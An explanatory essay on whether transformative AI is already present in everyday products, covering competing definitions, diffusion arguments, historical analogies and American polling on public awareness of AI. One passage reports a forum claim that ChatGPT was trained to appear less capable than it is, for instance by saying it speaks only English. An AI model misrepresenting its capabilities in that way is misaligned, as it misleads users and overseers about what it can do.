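# How to tell whether transformative AI is already present in the products people use

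## The question and why it is hard to answer

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term appears mostly in forecasts of the year such AI will arrive, which usually assume that it has not arrived yet. Some people argue instead that ordinary products already contain AI able to change society on this scale, and that most people have not noticed because the change has only begun to spread.

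In 2021 a participant in an online forum asked whether there was any consensus that transformative AI had not already arrived. The poster thought that in one sense it had. Even if chips stopped improving and researchers found nothing beyond the methods of the day, chiefly generative adversarial networks (which produce realistic images) and transformers (the design behind modern language models), the poster argued that AI would be in every product and almost every task once those methods had spread evenly through the economy. Robots would do most work, including most physical work, a universal basic income would support most people, and software would generate films and shows to each viewer's taste. When another participant raised doubts about the robots, the poster agreed that the transition was at a very early stage, but still called it more than 90% likely without any further breakthrough.

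The poster cited the industrial revolution as a precedent because it has also spread unevenly. American output per head in 1976, around the arrival of the personal computer, was about $27,400 in 2012 dollars. World output per head in 2019 was about $11,400. On those figures, much of the world has yet to finish industrialising, but nobody concludes that the industrial revolution never happened. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because people could observe fully industrialised countries, while the poster had no AI-saturated economy to observe and had to infer the end state from the methods.

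### The replies and the tests in them

One participant imagined taking away every product that relies on machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules). In this participant's view, the vast majority of people would see no difference, or would be a little better off because social media would manipulate their attention less, so comparing machine learning to computers or electricity looks absurd. A company can run a version of this experiment by switching a system off for some of its users and measuring what changes. But people may not notice every change. Someone who fails to get a loan because of an automated score may never learn that the score existed. The result also depends on what can replace the missing technology. An email service without a learned spam filter can fall back on hand-written rules, while a hospital without electricity has very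 little to fall back on.

Another participant asked whether current technology would raise the growth of world output to 10% a year or more. If not, it probably did not count as transformative. This test has the advantage that public statistics could settle it, but the industrial revolution would fail it. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, points out that annual growth in that period averaged below 3% and was remarkable because it continued for decades. A defender of the 10% figure can reply that growth before industrialisation was far slower, and that a comparable acceleration from today's rate would require a much higher figure than 3%. That seems fair, but it makes acceleration the test, and a society that AI remade over 150 years of ordinary growth would not pass.

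One participant compared robots to underground railways. A train that can run in a tunnel is a demonstration. After it come a dug tunnel, a working line and finally a citywide network, and by the participant's dates, New York took from 1869 to about 1940 to go from the first stage to the last. The participant knew of no commercial robot that used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), only of demonstrations by OpenAI and Google. The poster's examples included the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Tesla's cars and the Kiva robots that move goods around warehouses. The participant replied that the Roomba and the Kiva robots could both run on older mapping techniques without deep learning, but that a self-driving car or a robot that picks up soft, irregular objects does need it. It was not obvious, even to two people who knew the field, which familiar machines counted as evidence.

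Another objection was to the thought experiment itself. When a firm tries to put an existing method to a new use, it usually doesn't work at first, and someone has to have clever ideas to fix it. Several teams might fail to stop a drone from hitting branches before one succeeds, and historians won't call the result a breakthrough. The robots never arrive if "no further innovation" rules out this kind of work, but if such work is allowed, it is unclear how much of the eventual transition to credit to the methods of 2021. This is probably the most serious problem for the poster's argument, because it means there is no clear line between spreading a technology and inventing more of it. The objector added that even the poster's full list fell well short of an AI that could do every part of everyone's job, including making further inventions.

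The poster also suggested that the date of arrival may be knowable only in retrospect. The steam engine dates from 1698 and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving, from 1733, but the changes they began did not appear in the labour market until the 1800s. Even a well-informed person examining both machines in 1740 could not have told what they had started. Narayanan and Kapoor, from the opposite camp, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and whose use had immediate consequences. The effects of an AI system depend on what people build around it after its release, so nobody can determine them by examining the system on the day it comes out. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, considers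 current models already general but says we will never know exactly when they became so.

### Four claims in one question

The question "is it already here?" is hard to answer partly because it conflates four separate claims. The first is about capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. The second is that the system is in real use (deployment), the third is that its effects are large, and the fourth is that the public has not recognised what it is or what it can do.

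Capability, deployment, effect and users' awareness of AI can vary separately, as menu translation shows. A laboratory may have a program that translates menus perfectly but has never released it, so no diner benefits. Every phone may come with a translator, yet it has little effect if tourists still order by pointing at the pictures. The restaurants in a small town might use a crude word-for-word dictionary program, with very little capability, and still double their number of foreign customers. A diner may not realize that a machine translated the menu, even if the machine is mediocre and the restaurant is no busier than before. A diner may also credit AI with a translation that a person wrote.

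People who argue about whether transformative AI (TAI) has arrived often answer evidence for one of these claims with evidence about another. In *Is ChatGPT TAI?*, a later forum discussion of the same question, the original poster cited ChatGPT's million users in five days and the "code red" at Google, which saw a possible threat to its search business. Several replies pointed to what ChatGPT could not yet do, such as operate on its own. A product can spread quickly and still lack important capabilities, so both sides could have been right. One participant then argued that nobody could tell, because the developers had trained ChatGPT to appear less intelligent than it was. Another thought this went too far, since refusing to answer is not the same as admitting inability, but granted one exception, that ChatGPT might claim to communicate only in English when it could handle several other languages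 well. People can therefore use a product every day without seeing everything it can do.

By 2026 the claims of arrival had become bolder, and most were about AGI or superintelligence, terms for what a system can do. *AGI is here*, a forum post from February of that year, drew on about two weeks of using the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It judged them by the criteria its author would have given in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and the pursuit of goals. In the *AGI is Here* discussion that followed, one reader proposed a much stricter test, in which the system would have to beat half of the human participants on every computer task anyone could define. Failing a single task that a typical person can do would disqualify it. In September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought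 so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

An exchange between Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun shows how low a standard such statements have to meet. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. An AI could have both the mathematical ability Musk had in mind and the physical limitation LeCun described, and neither would show whether an economic transition has begun.

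### Models, products and diffusion

A model is a trained program, such as a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A product puts the model to some use. Diffusion is the spread of that product through the people and organisations that could benefit from it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of one person creating a new language model, another using it to power a better legal research tool, and law firms then having to take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls these stages invention, innovation and diffusion, and uses "adoption" only for the decision of a single person, team or firm.

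Each stage can stall. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a "big gap between models and products", because evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. A model can do well on test questions with clear answers and still be of limited help when instructions are vague, records are incomplete and mistakes have serious consequences. It is not yet clear how much this matters for the newest systems. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a review of that year's evidence, lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure the gap include simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager handles staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

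Releasing a product also does not mean that people use it much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Their earlier essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but mostly so rarely that it amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. These figures are too old to describe current use in such a fast-moving field. They still show that use can lag far behind access, and that a count of users is therefore weak evidence of a transition.

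Looking only at effects is not enough, because a large effect does not prove that advanced AI is behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, compiled about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them based on those predictions, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Such decisions can change a person's life. Yet most of the applications rely on decades-old statistics, chiefly regression, a formula that weighs a small number of recorded facts to produce a score. None of them use transformers, which the 2021 poster had in mind.

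A small effect does not prove that transformative AI is absent, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of the electric dynamo, which had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers.

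The dynamo comparison is risky, however, because people can use it to excuse any disappointment. A sceptic in the 2021 discussion chose a different precedent, the 3D printer, which enthusiasts had once expected to make everyone's clothes, furniture and toys at home for pennies. Either kind of technology has little visible effect on the statistics in its early years, so we can't distinguish a dynamo from a 3D printer by the lack of an effect alone. We also have to know what the technology can do and what still prevents its wider use.

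### Two ways of being wrong

An observer can overlook transformative AI that is already present or mistake something else for it. The first error leaves institutions preparing for a future event while the systems that matter are already in use without suitable rules or scrutiny. The second leads businesses to buy half-finished products and encourages people to trust a simple score because they imagine that something intelligent produced it.

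There is pressure both to say that transformative AI has arrived and to treat it as still to come. AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that part of the companies' market value may rest on those promises, which gives their leaders a strong reason to declare success. But one participant in 2021 observed that people use the term "transformative AI" largely to explain why new policy is needed, so they tend to apply it to what has not arrived rather than to the boring systems people already live with. The standard can also shift as the technology improves. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value and people move on to other work, so a definition of AGI based on "economically valuable" tasks comes to cover different tasks.

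The choice of test determines which mistake is more likely. A test that requires 10% annual growth, or better-than-typical performance on every computer task, will rarely give a false positive, but it could miss the first decades of a real transition. Counting users, or relying on impressive results from two weeks with a new model, gives an early answer but will often mislead. Waiting for the historical record should reduce both kinds of error, but the answer will come too late for most of the decisions that depend on it.

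## Definitions of transformative AI and the tests they imply

Whether transformative AI has arrived depends heavily on the definition. Some definitions concern what a system can do, and others how the world has changed since people began using it.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was preparing in 2016 to spend much more on the risks of advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term for AI's possible impact that avoided debates about whether machines could be conscious. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and considered whether AI could compare with them.

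### Karnofsky's two definitions

Under the first definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of those revolutions. The definition doesn't require any particular abilities. Whether an AI qualifies depends only on how much it changes the world, even if it is bad at most things or outperforms everyone at everything.

Karnofsky thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a second definition, which AI can satisfy by meeting any one of three conditions. The science condition covers AI that could, without help from human scientists, do all the scientific work needed to develop some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. The AI only has to be capable of working alone. Karnofsky thought human scientists might remain useful partners, and he specified unaided work to distinguish such systems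 clearly from the AI of 2016.

The work condition covers AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. Fixing the year keeps the standard from shifting as machines make old tasks cheap. Counting jobs and counting wages could give different results. Rich countries pay a large share of the world's wages, so software that did only well-paid office work would get closer to half the wages than to half the jobs, many of which involve farming, building or carrying things.

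The last condition covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI, if that technology itself becomes the main driver of the transition. Under this condition and the science condition, no one can say that the AI qualified until a transition has happened. Only the work condition depends purely on capability, so it is the only one that researchers could settle by testing a system.

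Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he expected that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. Suppose a company builds AI that can do most of the jobs of 2016 for about what people charge. Governments might ban it, or employers might see no reason to switch to something that costs the same. The AI would then meet the second definition as soon as it worked, but not the first, because no transition would have followed.

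Suppose AI never does more than a third of the world's paid work and always needs human scientists to work with it. It helps them develop a cheap fusion reactor in ten years instead of a hundred, and nearly free energy then remakes the world economy. This AI would meet the first definition because it brought about the transition. It would fail all three conditions of the second definition, because it could not do the scientists' whole job, it would fall short on both jobs and wages, and a fusion reactor is not a technology with AI at its centre.

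The fusion case is relevant to everyday products because many of them assist people instead of replacing them. A chatbot that cannot work on its own fails the science and work conditions, but that doesn't rule out a transition that people bring about with its help.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence, since a few very strong abilities might be enough. One of his examples is a leap in surveillance, in which AI greatly reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He declined to say whether this would count as transformative, because it would depend on how it played out. So even with the more detailed definition, it is not always possible to tell in advance whether a development would qualify.

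*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used a definition similar to Karnofsky's work condition, but it required AI to transform society by *replacing* humans in at least half of economically useful work. AI that met Karnofsky's condition but sat unused would fail the survey's definition, because people would still be doing the work. The survey also allowed for a collection of narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, that together replaced enough people, in which case no single product would be the transformative one.

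### Three levels of transformation

People also use "transformative" much more loosely. In 2018, for example, the White House said AI was already quickly transforming American life and business. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this ambiguity makes AI's effects hard to discuss or forecast. They propose three levels of transformation, all involving what they call practically irreversible change.

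Under this definition, a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, if undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. The definition includes the word "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change is practically irreversible if, by the time it has occurred, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

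They describe two ways a technology can have this effect. People can come to depend on it, as they have on electricity. Trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. A technology can also permanently change people's incentives. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers weigh the consequences of a conflict, although most people have never used anything that contains one. One participant in the 2021 forum discussion imagined what people would miss if a product disappeared. This test is a good way to detect dependence but is much less useful for detecting changed incentives.

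A change can be irreversible without being important. The QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, is now very hard to replace, even though many people consider its layout poor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions, breadth (how many aspects of life a change affects) and extremity (how large the change is for its time).

Their lowest level is "narrowly transformative" AI, which could lead to practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons had a comparable effect on warfare.

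The middle level requires change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, like the changes brought by electricity and the internal combustion engine. Both are general-purpose technologies. Following the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, with many different uses and many spillovers, meaning effects beyond the places where people first apply it. Steam power, railways, mass production and computers are other examples. Nuclear power is not usually counted as one, because its effects are concentrated in a few domains. A key sign that AI had reached this level would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Confusingly, they call the middle level simply "transformative AI", although AI could reach it without causing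 change as large as the industrial revolution.

"Radically transformative" AI, the level that corresponds to Karnofsky's first definition, must cause change extreme enough to radically shift measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No single technology is an analogue, because historians do not agree that any one invention caused either revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might be an exception, since it is a method that gives rise to a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

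Because the definition centers on irreversibility, a system can do enormous harm without being transformative. The definition excludes racial and gender bias in AI systems on the grounds that society has made progress against such biases and can, to a significant degree, reverse them. By the same reasoning, a scoring system that wrongly denied benefits to millions of people would not be transformative at any level if the government could later withdraw it and compensate them. That still seems a defensible use of the word.

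### Qualifying before anything has changed

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a given type of AI will do. A product can therefore qualify before it has changed anything. Under the same wording, the steam engine was at least a general-purpose technology in the making from its first appearance. The economic historian Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, dates that appearance to 1709, slightly later than the forum poster did, and says the engine's impact on the economy before 1830 was "not all that enormous". The engine still needed refinement, and people had good alternatives. A test based on potential would have given a positive answer more than a century before the engine's economic effects could confirm it.

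The same applies to surveillance software. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that widespread surveillance is already possible for anyone with enough money, and that politics matters more than technology in determining whether surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments. A face-recognition program would therefore be narrowly transformative before any government bought it, and the purchase would not change the program itself.

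Potential also has no obvious threshold. Enthusiasts once saw great potential in the 3D printer, and two people can disagree about the same product's potential because they imagine different uses. The definition used by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, partly addresses this by stating an assumption about use. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post from December 2020, quotes her as defining transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Because of that assumption, software could meet the definition while actual growth stayed flat.

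A good reason to keep the word "potential" is that a government that waits for a practically irreversible change to happen will be too late to undo it. A government deciding whether to regulate surveillance or drones is right to ask what the technology could do. But people who say that transformative AI has already arrived usually mean more than that something important might happen.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that wider use of existing AI, without further technical advances, would be enough for the lowest level. AI-driven surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of states, and swarms of lethal drones could change conflict as nuclear weapons did. For the middle level they looked mainly to two emerging techniques, large language models and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from stored records instead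 of live trial and error. They left open whether widespread use of existing machine learning might also reach the middle level. By their definitions, someone in 2021 could reasonably have said that narrowly transformative AI was already here, but could not have concluded from this that AI was about to transform everything else, because the lower levels do not reliably lead to the higher ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not directly lead to the much wider change that steam power did.

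### The size of the change

Many readers of Karnofsky's first definition imagine too small a change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller transformation. He compared six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, the energy people capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

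Muehlhauser estimates that average world life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. These figures come from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the personal research project behind the comparison. He believes that even a universal cure for cancer would probably matter vastly less than AI able to automate most human labour.

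These measures are incomplete. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social relationships, and his figures for energy and war-making capacity cover only the leading regions of East and West. For convenience, he assumed that the industrial revolution caused the changes he charted, but he called this assumption "quite plausibly wrong". The same uncertainty makes Karnofsky's first definition hard to apply to AI. If the cause of the largest transition in recorded history is still in doubt two centuries later, statistics alone are unlikely to prove that AI caused the next one.

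People also disagree about which past changes count as industrial revolutions. *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* sets five criteria: an industrial revolution must include a revolution in technology, change how people work, alter workplace relations, create new kinds of community and social ties, and transform societies and economies worldwide. The second and third industrial revolutions meet these criteria, but the fourth does not. Muehlhauser would probably call AI that matched the third a disappointment, so "comparable to an industrial revolution" is a demanding standard only if it refers to the first.

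Others deliberately choose an easier standard. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, reviewed the competing definitions and settled on "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", a phrase from the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe. This definition has the advantage of covering a large shift of power that barely affects output, but "radical" is no more precise than "comparable". The report also cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which half of respondents said that AI products had already profoundly changed their lives. Someone could take that as evidence of radical change, although a historian of the industrial revolution would probably want stronger evidence.

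A recent survey shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts estimated where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. SuperDataScience's *Odds of AGI by 2040?*, a podcast episode about the same panel, places the industrial revolution at Level 9. The experts therefore gave AI a 70% chance of reaching at least electricity's level by 2040 but, if the episode's placement is right, only a 35% chance of reaching at least the industrial revolution's.

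### Locked in by 1810

Muehlhauser also distinguished between when a transition becomes practically certain and when people feel its effects. He thought that within a few decades, developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if that impact had not yet occurred. Similarly, the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810.

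The long-run output figures on Muehlhauser's research page show how little of the effect had appeared by then. World output per person, in 1990 international dollars, was between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. From a starting point of 200, the total gain by 2000 was 6,339 dollars, of which only 100, or less than 2%, had arrived by 1850. Measured as proportional growth, the share is about 12%. On either measure, if Muehlhauser is right about 1810, the transition was practically certain when almost none of it had happened.

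People living in Britain would have had trouble seeing it too. In 1830, according to Mokyr, a traveller could cross much of the country without seeing a factory chimney, and the modern sector employed perhaps 10% of workers. Real wages improved very little until the mid-1840s, partly because of rapid population growth, bad harvests and war. An economist who looked only at wages might have concluded that the new machines had little effect.

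But the outcome may not have been certain in 1810. Muehlhauser offers the date as an illustration and does not argue for it. Mokyr thinks that if Britain had had only the steam engine, the period would have resembled the fifteenth century, with isolated breakthroughs that eventually petered out. Britain instead had many advances across industries, from iron and cotton to gas lighting and food canning, and these made the difference. To know in 1810 that the transition was locked in, an observer would have needed to know that enough of these advances would continue, which is much harder than seeing that one machine worked.

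Kokotajlo gives another example of an outcome that may have been settled before it showed up in economic growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he argues that people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly following its ancient trend, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns that humanity could similarly lose most of its ability to reduce AI risks before growth accelerates, though he grants that this could also happen later and that the analogy is far from perfect. In his example, the distribution of power had become hard to change, but industrialisation might still never have followed.

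The 2021 forum poster made a claim about lock-in, and the figure of more than 90% is high but still short of practically certain. To test such a claim, we would have to list what could still prevent the transition, such as a ban, a war, high running costs or a missing invention, and show that none of them realistically would. A missing invention is the hardest to rule out, because applying an existing method to a new use often requires new ideas.

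### Three readings of "already here"

"Transformative AI is already here" can mean that the necessary capability exists, that the transition is locked in, or that the transition is under way. The difference is easier to see in a smaller change. Suppose a program can do all of a bookkeeper's work for less than a bookkeeper's pay. The capability exists as soon as the program works, even if nobody buys it. The end of human bookkeeping may be locked in once tax offices accept the program's accounts and any firm that doesn't use it will lose money, even if every bookkeeper still has a job. The transition is under way when firms start to employ fewer bookkeepers.

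These things don't have to happen in that order. Firms might dismiss bookkeepers because of a cheap program that does only half the job. If they rehired the bookkeepers after a year of mistakes, the change would have begun without becoming irreversible.

The capability reading is the easiest to check but the least informative about the world. If Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AI may well be capable of bringing about a transition, but that would not show that one has begun. The lock-in reading is more informative, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on an argument about what would happen if AI stopped improving.

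Whether a transition is under way depends partly on what happens later. We can observe that productivity is rising or that certain jobs are disappearing, but we cannot observe that these are the first years of a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, because the first years of an ordinary boom could look the same. In 1997 Mokyr, a leading expert on the industrial revolution, asked whether information technology and the other advances since 1950 amounted to a new one, and he left the question to future historians.

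Each definition leads to a question that evidence could answer, though some answers would come decades later than others. In the table, "weaker" marks a definition that AI could meet without a change as large as the industrial revolution.

| Definition | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Earliest possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, first definition | Has AI brought about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution? | A lasting break in long-run measures such as income and life expectancy, with good reason to think AI caused it | Probably decades after the change begins |
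| Karnofsky, science condition | Could AI alone have done the scientists' work behind a technology that drove such a transition? | Complete research projects without human help, and later agreement on what drove the transition | The ability, once AI demonstrates it; the full condition, only after the transition |
| Karnofsky, work condition | Can AI do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016? | Trials on a representative sample of those tasks, including physical ones, with all costs counted | As soon as such AI exists, before anyone adopts it |
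| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology | Is surveillance, autonomous weapons or a similar technology the main driver of such a transition? | A lasting change in society, and a comparison of the technology's role with that of politics and other causes | Once the transition is recognisable |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Has AI transformed society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work? | Records of who or what does the work, and of the wider social effects | When the replacement has happened |
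| Cotra, as Kokotajlo quotes her | Would the software make world growth ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable? | Measured gains where people already use it, and a model of full adoption | Before wide adoption, if the model is reliable |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative (weaker) | Could AI irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare? | A working system and a realistic account of its wider use; for actual change, failed or unaffordable attempts to go back | Potential, when the system works; actual change, after it has taken hold |
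| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level (weaker) | Could AI irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did? | Many uses and spillovers; for actual change, a rise in productivity across the economy | Potential, in the early years of use; actual change, probably decades later |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Could AI radically change the measures of human progress? | For potential, an argument from what AI can do; for actual change, the same evidence as for Karnofsky's first definition | Potential, before the change; actual change, probably decades after it begins |
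| Centre for Future Generations, following Dafoe (weaker) | Has AI radically changed welfare, wealth or power? | Data on incomes, health and the control of institutions, with an agreed meaning of "radical" | When such a change is large enough to measure |
| Muehlhauser, locked in | Would the transition now happen even if AI improved no further? | A list of what could still stop it, and good evidence that nothing on the list will | Possibly decades before most effects, but with certainty only in retrospect |

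## Whether the public knows which products contain AI

No definition of transformative AI requires people to notice it. AI could cause a transition as large as the industrial revolution even if people attributed the change to better phones. But the claim that such AI is already here and has gone unnoticed is partly about what people know, and pollsters can check that part.

Recognition means knowing that a product contains AI and knowing what that AI can do. Polls mostly measure whether people know the AI is there. Pollsters usually ask people whether they have used AI lately, then ask which of several products they have used, and compare the answers. If someone reports using no AI but has recently talked to Siri, the pollster counts that as a failure of recognition. Much of the result depends on which products the pollster decides contain AI.

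### The 64% who did not realise

The polling firm Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, surveyed nearly 4,000 American adults this way in late 2024. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Yet 99% had used at least one of six listed kinds of product that week, and 83% had used at least four. Half of those who said they had not used AI had used five or six of the listed kinds.

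Gallup's headline was that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it. That figure combines the 50% who said no, an answer Gallup's own list contradicts, with the people who were unsure. Combining them is defensible, since an unsure person has not realised. But someone who suspects that a weather app contains AI and cannot check differs from someone who is wrong.

Gallup's list of AI products includes some doubtful cases. Weather apps and websites had the most users (87%), followed by streaming services (83%), online shops (82%), and social media and navigation apps (81% each). Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A weather website may not meet that definition, because forecasts have long come from simulations of atmospheric physics and the website may only display them. An online shop may use machine learning to rank its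 goods, but a customer who types in a part number and buys the only result has hardly used it. People who use these products in these ways could reasonably say they had used no AI.

The sixth product, voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, much more clearly contains AI. Half of all adults had used one that week, including 35% of those who said they had not used AI and 47% of those who were unsure. The assistant users in these two groups make up about 24% of all adults, so a list containing only assistants would have cut the headline figure from 64% to about 24%. Even so, almost half of the people who used an assistant did not report using AI.

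Gallup's method can also overstate recognition. Someone who has used ChatGPT but doesn't know that a navigation app contains AI would answer yes and count among the 36% who realised they used AI. Pollsters have to ask about each product separately to find out what people know about it.

### A quiz on six everyday uses

Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes a quiz on which everyday products use AI, taken by 11,004 American adults in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Each of the six questions listed four options, only one of which used AI, plus "not sure". Sixty-eight percent correctly chose fitness trackers, 65% customer service chatbots, 64% product recommendations, 62% security cameras that recognise faces, 57% music playlists and 51% email spam filters. The average score was 3.7 out of six. Thirty percent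 got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer.

Fewer people probably knew the answers than the scores suggest. In the customer service question in Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, the wrong options included an FAQ page and a feedback survey, so someone who had never thought about the matter could pick the chatbot by elimination. Others may have guessed. If everyone who didn't know the answer to the spam question had guessed at random, a quarter of them would have been right, and only about 35% of adults would have known the answer.

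Even with that correction, the quiz suggests that ignorance explains only part of Gallup's gap. In 2022 almost two-thirds of Americans could pick out product recommendations as AI from a list. Two years later 82% had used an online shop in the past week, but only 36% said they had used AI at all. Many people apparently know that recommendations use AI but don't think of them when asked whether they have used AI lately.

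### Chatbots and the rise in reported use

Pew has also asked a broader question several times: "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Some shares below are sums of rounded figures and could be off by a point.

| Survey | Interact with AI several times a day or more | Interact less than several times a week | Have heard or read a lot about AI |
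|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 27% | 44% | 26% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 50% | – |
| August 2024 | 27% | 43% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 31% | 38% | 47% |
| February 2026 | 36% | 34% | 48% |

The first column does not rise steadily. Fewer people reported frequent contact with AI more than a year after ChatGPT's release than in the weeks after it. The 2022 survey also included the quiz, and if the quiz came first, it might have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. The figures have clearly risen since early 2024.

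It is less clear how much of that increase comes from people recognizing AI in products they already used. Someone who starts using ChatGPT every day will report more contact with AI even if they haven't noticed the AI in their email or maps. Knowledge of AI does seem to matter. In 2022, 44% of people with a perfect quiz score reported contact several times a day, compared with 12% of people who scored two or less. But people who know more about AI may also use more of it.

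The wording of the question also affects the answers a lot. In August 2024, 57% of Pew's respondents said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. About three months later, only 36% of Gallup's said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Habits are unlikely to have changed that much in one autumn. Pew asked for an impression of how often people interact with AI, while Gallup asked about a particular week and offered an "unsure" answer, which Pew did not. People may also feel that they "interact" with things they would not say they "use". The 21-point difference between the two national polls is larger than the entire change in Pew's series since 2022.

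In 2026 Pew also asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Only 2% named virtual assistants, another 2% named social media, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. These answers show what people are likely to have in mind when a pollster asks how often they interact with AI, but they don't prove that people are unaware of other types.

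However, only 16% of adults use a chatbot several times a day or more, so at least 20% of adults must be counting something besides chatbots when they report frequent contact with AI. Some may mean the AI summaries above search results, which 60% say they read, or smart speakers, which 35% own. Search engines usually label those summaries as AI. Recognition has probably risen for products labeled as AI, but there is little evidence either way about older products that aren't. Giving the 2022 quiz to a new sample would be a good way to find out.

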